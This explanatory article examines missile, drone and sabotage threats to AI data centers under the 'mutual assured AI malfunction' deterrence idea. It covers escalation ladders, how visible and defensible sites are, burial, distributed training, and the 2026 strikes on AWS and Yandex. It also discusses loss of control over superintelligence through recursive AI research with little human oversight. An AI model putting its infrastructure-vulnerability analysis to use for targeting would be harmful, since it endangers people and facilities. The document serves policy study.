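# Kinetic Strikes on Data Centers in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

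## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and where do kinetic strikes stand in it?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers, in which any state that seeks dominance through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes sabotage ranging from quiet tampering to missile attacks. Kinetic strikes, which use missiles, bombs or drones to destroy by physical force, are near the top of that range. They would target data centers (the large buildings full of chips on which companies train and run AI systems) and the power plants that supply them.

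Data centers matter here because training and running advanced AI takes a great deal of compute, meaning processing power, mostly from AI chips. Training uses compute to produce model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. A missile can destroy the compute in a building, but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

### Why a rival's superintelligence would frighten a state

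The case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) starts from the dangers of superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes two possible outcomes for a state that builds such a system. If the state keeps control of it, it could undermine its rivals' security. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger, including the state itself. Rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases, so they do not need to know beforehand which one they face.

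In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe the threat from a state that keeps control of a superintelligent system. The system might design missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, but they put more weight on speed. With sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers, the state could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might eventually neutralize other countries' nuclear arsenals. They think this would threaten a rival great power's existence, which most military disadvantages do not.

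Promises of restraint would not settle the matter. Russia, in their example, would take little comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains the difficulty: whatever the United States pledges before it gains an overwhelming advantage, the ordinary pressures that hold states to their word would no longer bind it afterwards. (ASI, for artificial superintelligence, is the usual abbreviation.)

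The fear also depends on how a small lead could become a large one. Delaney and Peter Wildeford, two of the paper's critics, had pointed out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, too small a gap to suggest that either country is close to world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja answer with intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A country that got this working could scale up its research so fast that a lead of months would grow much larger. They also see a heightened risk of losing control of the process, since humans would barely supervise it, so even the builder's allies would have cause for alarm. Recursion in this strict sense is different from engineers using AI to help write code, though the line may be blurry in practice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the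 Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AI companies' reliance on coding agents is arguably an early stage of the same feedback loop.

Rendall and his co-authors think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent. Delaney similarly argues that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off any network, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal at once would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. These are good reasons to question how dangerous a monopoly on superintelligence would be, but weaker reasons to expect calm, because governments can act on mistaken fears. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a disarming first strike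 could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

Delaney breaks the whole argument into three claims and puts a number on each, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the builder. (He adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.) He gives about 70% to the claim that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Given that expectation, he puts at about 60% the chance that China would take hostile action which delays American AI by at least six months. Given both, he puts at another 60% the chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying through:

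0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

So he gives MAIM roughly one chance in four of slowing AI development by six months or more. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, and he says the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Still, the arithmetic shows that MAIM can look plausible at every step and be more likely to fail than to succeed.

Delaney also separates two claims that people often conflate. "Descriptive MAIM" is the prediction that this dynamic will take hold. "Normative MAIM" is the further view that it offers the safest realistic path and that governments should strengthen it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold both, though someone could accept the prediction and still fear the outcome.

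### How the threat would deter

To deter an action is to make it less attractive by worsening its expected consequences. *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a country arms its ally so that an invader expects to be beaten. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm, so that the aggressor ends up worse off even if it gets what it wanted. Economic sanctions against an invader are the usual example.

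MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial. It threatens to make the project of a state racing for superintelligence fail before it is finished, wasting the billions spent on it. Deterrence scholars often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. According to MIRI, however, denial may be too weak a deterrent unless it nearly guarantees failure, and Abecassis doubts that sabotaging an AI project could do that. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that wants to stop its rival will be tempted to turn to punishment, which is more dangerous for everyone.

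The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retain enough weapons to destroy it in return. The two are less alike than their names suggest, because MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of action before a rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

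They call this "preemption". In stricter international relations usage, preemption forestalls an imminent attack, while a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Bombing a data center where a superintelligence is still in training would be preventive. Calling the strike preemptive helps justify it by treating the unfinished project as an imminent attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja do argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war.

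Wildeford and Delaney objected that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, including reliable retaliation and a clear way to tell who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither. A rival acts first, disrupting the project when it comes to see it as an imminent danger, and the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody ever proves who did it. This answer works well for hacking and tampering but less well for a missile salvo, because its origin would be hard to hide and the victim might retaliate in kind against the state that launched it.

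MAIM also differs from MAD in what counts as success. MAD succeeds when nobody fires, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, expects states to carry out some of the milder sabotage and regards it partly as a way of communicating. The aim is to hold off destabilizing projects only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, where participants play out a crisis between governments, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret while both projects continued at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is small.

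### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile actions from mildest to most severe, and each step is a rung. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use "maiming attack" for any attack meant to disable or slow a rival's AI project. Their ladder has five rungs, and not all of them are maiming attacks.

Espionage is the lowest level of escalation. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is. This does no direct harm, but every higher level depends on the information. Hendrycks and Khoja expect little hesitation about spying, since intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. They also consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax.

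The next option is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker secretly interferes with a project, for instance by tampering with training so that the finished model performs badly. The victim may blame bad luck or bad engineering. Abecassis is not sure this would fool developers for long, because they track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version when something goes wrong. Secret attacks can also damage machinery, as the computer worm Stuxnet did to Iran's uranium centrifuges, though he reports that it probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

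The third rung is an overt cyberattack, in which the attacker still uses code but gives up secrecy in return for a larger effect. The victim can see the disruption and knows that somebody caused it on purpose.

The fourth rung is kinetic attack, which the paper describes as the physical destruction of data centers "or corresponding power plants". It is the last rung aimed at the AI project itself. Above it is the top rung, broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis reads this top rung as a move from denial to punishment, because the damage no longer serves only to make the project fail.

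A ladder of attacks ordered by severity gives the state under pressure a chance to back down at each step. It also suits an attacker who can only learn whether the milder methods work by trying them. Delaney adds that the steps can reveal a state's limits even if it never announced them. He expects China would begin with hacking and small acts of sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse.

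Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary", and popular accounts from their side mostly leave out missiles. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their essay for general readers in Time, describes the threatened sabotage as cyberattacks on data centers and does not mention physical strikes. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also gives cyberattacks as its example.

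The forecast that kinetic strikes are "likely unnecessary", however, holds only as long as tampering and hacking work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who regard deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, explain in *Against racing to AGI* how that could change. AI may improve surveillance and make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If leading projects also became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of ballistic missiles, a situation they judge dangerously unstable. Better computer security could therefore make rivals more likely to escalate to kinetic strikes.

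Hendrycks and Khoja also rely on the possibility of kinetic strikes more than "likely unnecessary" would suggest. One reason they give for why states can sabotage AI development is that data centers are too big and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, out of reach of conventional weapons. This vulnerability helps make the whole threat of sabotage believable, even if no state ever bombs a data center.

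### What changes when the attack is open and physical

A developer can often restore corrupted software from a backup, but it has to replace chips and buildings destroyed by a missile strike. This makes a strike attractive to a state that has tried the lower steps on the escalation ladder and seen its rival carry on.

A kinetic strike may also kill people, which is one reason *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centers away from cities. Nor is it deniable, so the victim can't pretend that nothing happened. A government can investigate a mysterious software fault quietly, but when its buildings are burning on television it has to answer to its public, and its choices narrow quickly. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see a strike on a data center as a far broader assault than the attacker intended.

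Cyberattacks between rivals are already routine, but Delaney judges physical strikes on another country's civilian AI projects to be far outside the present norms of international conduct. Abecassis argues that an attack everyone can see carries heavy diplomatic and military risks for the attacker, so a rival may doubt that anyone would go through with it. He allows that working up the escalation ladder could gradually remove that doubt.

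Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues have called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance, and that sabotage is self-defense. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to follow strategic realities, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right in the long run, but the new norm would need to be in place, or nearly so, before a kinetic strike. Delaney worries that such a radical change in foreign and military policy might not come in time.

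### An earlier proposal and a longer ladder

The idea of bombing data centers to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. Its best-known statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a Time magazine essay that called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, lower the cap over the years, and track every AI chip sold, with no exemption for militaries. If intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear states should be willing to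 run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Yudkowsky's airstrike has the same target as MAIM's fourth rung, but its purpose is to enforce a ban that applies to everyone, including the states that send the aircraft. MAIM needs no treaty, at least in its minimal form. AI development continues, and each power watches the others and threatens projects that look like a bid for dominance or a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable versions would add verification and enforcement, which would make MAIM more similar to Yudkowsky's scheme but not identical.

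Readers discussing Yudkowsky's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed from the start whether his proposal should be called "enforcement." One objected that a strike on a country that never signed the treaty cannot be treaty enforcement. Another compared the proposal to the ban on biological weapons, arguing that a state flagrantly ignoring that ban could expect diplomacy first, then sanctions, and possibly force, whether or not it had signed. The objection seems right under ordinary treaty law, which binds only the states that consent to it, but the reply describes how powerful states might act anyway.

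Delaney's list of possible attacks, partly drawn from *Superintelligence Strategy* and partly his own, goes further than the paper's ladder. It leaves out espionage and begins with cyberattacks. Next comes untraceable sabotage, in which he includes physical damage by hired criminals, up to blowing up a data center. A state could therefore destroy a data center without being identified, whereas a missile strike would show who was responsible.

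The third step on Delaney's list, after untraceable sabotage, is frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers. The fourth is conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid, and the fifth is tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The sixth is a set of nuclear bursts high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the continental United States. He expects such bursts to set AI development back by years. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

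The nuclear steps in Delaney's ladder give a state another option if conventional strikes on data centers fail. It could still attack AI infrastructure with nuclear weapons, whereas in the paper's ladder it has nothing left to try against the AI project itself and must turn to other targets. In practice, conventional and nuclear strikes may be harder to tell apart than the separate steps suggest. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, apparently give it no way to launch a strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. If China launched a conventional strike, the fourth step, the United States might prepare for a nuclear one, the fifth, while the missiles were still in the air.

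## How exposed is a large AI data center to physical attack?

The data centers that train the most advanced AI models are closer in scale to power stations than to office buildings. Their main halls are filled with chips in tall cabinets called racks. According to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a training rack draws 100 kilowatts or more, about as much as eighty American homes use on average. Air can't remove much more heat than that from one rack, so racks that draw more power need liquid cooling. Many older data centers lack both the pipes and the power supply for these racks.

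A modern data center is easy to recognize from above because its chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to be released outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research institute's analysts search satellite images for cooling units on the roofs or around the buildings, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Some sites also have their own gas turbines. The analysts have found Amazon and Microsoft projects by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

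Researchers can follow construction in China in the same way. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI's entry on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, estimates when buildings started up partly from signs that the cooling fans were turning. A great power's intelligence service can presumably do better than a research institute that buys commercial images.

Still, the method has gaps. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling equipment outside and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch expects that design to become less workable as racks draw more power. Sites below about 100 megawatts are also harder to find. Even when a huge data center is visible, the images don't show who is using its chips, or whether they are being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

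### How much compute is in one place

Epoch AI estimates the size of 99 sites, most of them in the United States. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022) that would match a site's performance. These are the five largest by power in late 2026:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
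| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The figures are rough, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Colossus 2 only 946 megawatts, which would put New Carlisle first. The sites are growing quickly. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

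A rough estimate of how much American compute these five sites hold is possible from Epoch's numbers. Together they have 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts at all the sites that Epoch tracks, or 28%. Epoch thinks its database covers about 46% of the world's AI compute. The United States has about 70% of the world total, according to an Epoch estimate that Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports. Using power as a stand-in for compute:

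0.28 × 0.46 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.18

Five sites hold a little under a fifth of American AI compute, and the largest of them holds about a twentieth. Given the uncertainty about Epoch's coverage alone, the five-site share could be anywhere from 12% to 32%.

China's compute looks more dispersed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Two large Chinese sites in Epoch's data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei (about 130,000) and Huawei's at Horinger (81,000), together equal about 8% of that total. The total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the two sites' share of the compute inside China must be higher.

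*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 hyperscale and large data centers in China in 2023. Buildings from that period may lack the power and liquid cooling that frontier training now needs, so fewer of them may be usable as a reserve. China's chips are also less power-efficient. Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2, so a Chinese site has to be larger and hotter to do the same work.

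For a state planning to stop one project, how the developer spreads its chips across sites matters more than national totals. Epoch lists Anthropic as a user of at least six operating sites and OpenAI of at least five. Either could lose its largest site and still have hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents elsewhere, if it took them away from paying customers. This supports the argument in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could move training to another facility after a strike. The paper offers no evidence of its own, and the move would only work if the other facility was about as modern as the lost one.

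### Can air defense protect a site?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that above-ground data centers "cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles". This claim, a premise for their discussion of burial, is too strong as written, and they give no source or argument for it.

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles have flown that fast since the 1950s, and the word now usually refers to newer weapons that also maneuver, which makes their path hard to predict. In May 2023 Ukraine used an American Patriot battery to shoot down a Kinzhal, which Russia advertises as hypersonic, and the Pentagon confirmed the interception. A Patriot battery defends a small area, but this is much less of a drawback when protecting a campus a few kilometers across than when protecting a country.

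The Kinzhal, however, is an air-launched ballistic missile, so intercepting it is only weak evidence that defenses could stop hypersonic gliders. The interceptor that the United States wants for gliders is still in development. Most of the largest American sites are far inland, so a missile launched from China would need intercontinental range to reach them. The main American defense against intercontinental missiles is 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, a number suited to a small North Korean attack but not to a determined Chinese or Russian one.

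Even a good defense leaks. Suppose it stops each incoming missile with a probability of 90%, and that each interception is independent of the others. The chance of stopping all ten missiles in a salvo is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the attacker would expect about one to get through. One hit might not disable a campus with several buildings, and the attacker would have to plan for that by firing more. Air defense therefore makes a strike larger without ruling it out. A larger salvo is also easier to mistake for the start of a general war, especially given Delaney's point that the United States could not tell whether China's long-range missiles were carrying nuclear warheads.

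Clancy and Naugle see Iran's drone attack on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as a sign of how vulnerable very expensive sites are to cheap weapons. But drones are slow, and guns, jammers and small interceptors can stop many of them at far lower cost than a Patriot missile. The Gulf sites were also close to Iran, whereas no rival great power could reach Texas or Ohio with cheap drones launched from its own territory.

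Hendrycks and Khoja say that defending AI development against all the ways a rival might sabotage it would trade off heavily with competitiveness. For air defense of a few large sites, the main obstacle is the shortage of batteries and interceptors, which armies already want for bases, cities and allies. Money is a smaller obstacle, since a Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly a billion dollars, while Epoch puts the cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt.

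### Can a state bury one?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long as a standard build, adding several years, and would bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They again cite no source for either number, so both need checking against what is known about construction.

The claim about time holds up fairly well. Epoch reports that the largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Three to five times that is about six to ten years for the slower builds. Dinorwig, a pumped-storage power station of about 1.7 gigawatts inside a Welsh mountain, took from 1974 to 1984 to build, though the job included water tunnels and work on reservoirs that a data center would not need. A state could save time by using an existing mine. A data center already operates in a former mine at Lefdal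 in Norway, cooled by water from a fjord, but it is far smaller than a frontier training site.

A delay of that length matters more for AI than for hydropower. Builders must choose the size of the cavern before they dig, and if the largest data center keeps doubling in size every ten months, it will be about five times as large in two years. A bunker that matched the largest surface site but opened two years after it would be about a fifth the size of the new leader. Hendrycks and colleagues say that enlarging an underground site tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult, which seems right. The excavation would also be visible for years, giving rivals time to object or interfere.

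The claim about cost is harder to support for a site of today's size. Epoch's figure is $38 billion per gigawatt, of which about $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction and land. Burial raises only the $12 billion, since the chips cost the same underground. There is no good published figure for how much more a cavern of this kind would cost, so the table below shows the effect of multiplying the $12 billion by three and by five.

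| Power for computing | Above ground | Construction costs 3× | Construction costs 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $38 billion | $62 billion | $86 billion |
| 2.26 GW (the largest planned for 2028) | $86 billion | $140 billion | $195 billion |
| 5 GW | $190 billion | $310 billion | $430 billion |

For a buried one-gigawatt data center to cost $300 billion, construction would have to cost about 23 times as much as usual. At five gigawatts, three times as much would be enough, but the same site above ground would cost $190 billion. The paper's $300 billion figure is therefore plausible for a future project several times larger than any data center operating in 2026. For a site of today's size, the years of delay are a better argument against burial than the added cost.

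Cooling is the remaining difficulty. A one-gigawatt site gives off about a gigawatt of heat even when it is underground, and the operator has to move that heat to the surface or into a large body of water. Hydropower caverns are a poor guide to doing this because most of their energy leaves by cable as electricity. Burial could shield the chips from many conventional weapons, but it would not conceal the site. At the scale of the largest sites, the heat and the excavation make it unlikely that a state could develop advanced AI underground in relative secrecy, a possibility Wildeford and Delaney raise.

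### Spreading the training over many sites

Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that AI development may stop depending on particular buildings. This is the most serious challenge to the idea that a few missiles could stop a project, and whether it holds depends on how well training works when it is split between distant data centers.

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how every weight should change, and pool the results. Chips in the same building pool results over extremely fast links. To spread training across several sites, engineers usually give each site a full copy of the model and its own share of the data, and the sites exchange their calculated weight changes over long-distance fiber.

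Exchanging weight changes between sites slows training. If a model has a trillion weights and each change takes two bytes, each site must send two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, per full exchange. That takes 16 seconds on a link that carries a trillion bits per second. If a training step takes only a few seconds, the chips will be idle most of the time.

One way around this is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site takes hundreds of training steps on its own before it shares anything. A 16-second exchange adds little time if it happens once every 500 steps, and compressing the data shortens it further. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the combined model can learn less from the same amount of compute, and this inefficiency tends to grow as more sites join. Each site must also be large enough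 to hold the whole model, and a slow site can delay the others.

The largest documented run over the ordinary internet by early 2026 appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that a project called Templar trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

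Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in about nine minutes, so scattered volunteers have far less computing power than frontier developers. The estimate is based on Epoch's figure for the speed of an H100 and on the assumption that the chips reach 30% of it in practice.

Companies that own both the data centers and the fiber between them have done much larger training runs across multiple sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, and outsiders estimate that the run used around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times more than Covenant-72B. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same training job. AI companies now rarely publish the size of their runs, so the record for 2026 is not public.

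China has a strong reason to link its data centers, since its individual sites are smaller. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data center services company Introl, describes a Chinese research network that connects 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure needs independent confirmation, and even if correct, it does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model on the network.

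It is therefore already practical to distribute computing over a handful of large, well-connected sites, but not over thousands of small ones. An intermediate number of sites could matter most. A dozen sites of 90 megawatts each would together have about as much power as New Carlisle, and each would be small enough to fall in the range where Epoch finds data centers harder to spot. The sites would need fast fiber between them and would lose some efficiency, but a state that cared more about survival than speed might accept that.

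Spreading a training run across several sites makes the run harder to stop, though it does not make any one building safer. If a run uses ten equal sites and the software can carry on without a missing one, destroying a single site slows the work by about a tenth, and the others still hold copies of the weights. To stop the run, the attacker would have to hit most of the ten at about the same time, in different parts of the country. The example escalation ladder from Hendrycks and colleagues places a large-scale attack on many data centers at the top, with broader hostilities, above the kinetic rung.

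## What did the 2026 attacks on data centers do?

Drone attacks in two wars in 2026 provided some of the first direct evidence of what happens to large data centers when they are attacked with explosives. In March, Iranian drones hit buildings in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which rents computing and storage to other organizations. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Neither attacker is known to have been trying to stop an AI project, so the attacks are better evidence about damage and recovery than about deterrence.

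### The first strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran answered with missiles and drones against targets across the Gulf. On March 1, AWS reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates, "creating sparks and fire", according to a notice quoted by 404 Media. Firefighters shut off power to the building and its generators. AWS did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, according to The Stack. It said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain.

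AWS said the strikes damaged structures and interrupted the power supply, and that in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AWS gave no count of destroyed servers.

Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centers, and keeps the zones apart but within 100 kilometers of one another. If a fire or power failure stops one zone, the others can take over. But the drones badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates, Goel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. The third kept running, with problems in some of its services.

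Nearly 60 AWS services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. The main storage service soon accepted new data again, but EnterpriseAM reported that customers still could not reliably access data they had stored before the strikes. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery apps in the region also had trouble.

AP judged the disruption limited and local, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world. Customers with copies in another region could restart there. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that government agencies, banks and hospitals that must by law keep their data inside the country had to wait for repairs.

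### Still offline in September

The attacks continued after the first week of March. On March 24, Amazon confirmed a new disruption in Bahrain after further drone attacks but did not specify the damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Drones struck Amazon's Bahrain sites again in April. By April 30, AWS was telling customers that neither region could support their applications and that it had suspended billing. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could be nearly six months away.

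On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS gave up on restoring much of the data. It could not restore anything that customers had kept only in the Emirati zone that caught fire on March 1. For Bahrain, it said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring data that customers had not already moved. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a company statement that the damage had spread over several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

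AWS wrote off the data and said it was replacing the infrastructure in the Emirates, but gave no date for reopening. That is narrower than the claim in some headlines that Amazon could not reactivate the sites at all. Most customers of the Emirati region had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

Iran hit these sites repeatedly, so the six-month outage doesn't show that one drone strike would close a data center for that long. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran used missiles as well as drones. The threat of further strikes continued into September, which gave Amazon little reason to hurry new servers into buildings within Iranian range. The length of the outage therefore reflects both the damage and how unattractive it was to rebuild there. A government racing for superintelligence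 would have far more reason to rebuild quickly, though it would also have to worry about a second attack.

### Iran's claims

Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Amazon confirmed the drone strikes and the damage and attributed both to the conflict in the region, but did not discuss a motive.

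Other Iranian claims have weaker support. In April, TechTarget cited a Financial Times report that a news outlet affiliated with the Guards had said Iran targeted Microsoft facilities as well as Amazon's. By then, Amazon was the only cloud company to have reported damage. The claim might be false, or Iran might have aimed at a Microsoft site and missed. Iran also cited Project Nimbus to justify its attacks, but Amazon and Google, not Microsoft, hold that $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government and military.

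Iranian state media later claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the data center in Bahrain. Amazon has not used that word, but the difference hardly matters to customers whose only copy of their data was there.

The strikes had one possible connection to AI. The American military runs an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its systems, and the article does not say whether Claude was running in the buildings Iran hit.

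### The Emirates' planned AI campus

The Emirates had hoped to become a world center for AI computing. In May 2025 officials announced a data center complex with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about four times the power available for computing at the largest site operating in late 2026. They expected OpenAI to take a fifth of it. By September 2026 nobody had signed a lease for OpenAI's share, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Officials had hinted at putting data centers underground, and another option was to place drone defenses near the sites. Reuters reported on September 11 that the Emirates were revising their AI data center plans after the attacks.

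The revision is good evidence that the strikes affected a large AI project without hitting it. The missing lease is weaker evidence. OpenAI's share of the campus had already gone about nine months without a lease when the war began, so the war cannot explain the whole delay. If the Emirates do build underground, the project will also test the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that building underground takes three to five times as long.

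### Three Yandex sites in four days

The Ukrainian strikes followed a month of Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecom infrastructure, including targets in central Kyiv. Some Ukrainian data centers suspended operations, and one attack briefly cut 100,000 households off from the internet, according to Reuters reporting in Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

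The dates and effects in the table come from Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026). The Kaluga site's size comes from The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*, and the Vladimir site's size from Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*.

| Site | Date | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
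| Sasovo | October 8 | tens of thousands of servers | Fire; the whole site stopped |
| Kaluga | October 9 | 63 MW by design | Several modules disabled |
| Vladimir | October 11 | about 40 to 50 MW | The whole site stopped |

Yandex said no employees were hurt. In Vladimir, the attack also knocked out two electrical substations, and authorities evacuated the nearest residents.

The outage worsened as Yandex lost more sites. After the first strike, Yandex said that its main consumer services were working, although outside companies that rented its servers, including the property website Cian, had trouble. After the third, more than 80 services failed or faltered. Yandex Cloud, the company's server rental business, told customers that it was in "emergency mode" and that they should use whatever recovery plans they had. A person familiar with Yandex's systems had told The Bell, a Russian business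 publication, that the company could cope with losing one data center, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three would endanger its core services, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

Drones hit data centers belonging to two more Russian companies that month. On October 14, one struck a data center in the Saratov region owned by Sber, the country's biggest bank. On the night of October 18, another struck a data center near St. Petersburg owned by the social media company VK, which said its services continued as normal. Users may therefore notice little when a single strike hits a company with capacity elsewhere.

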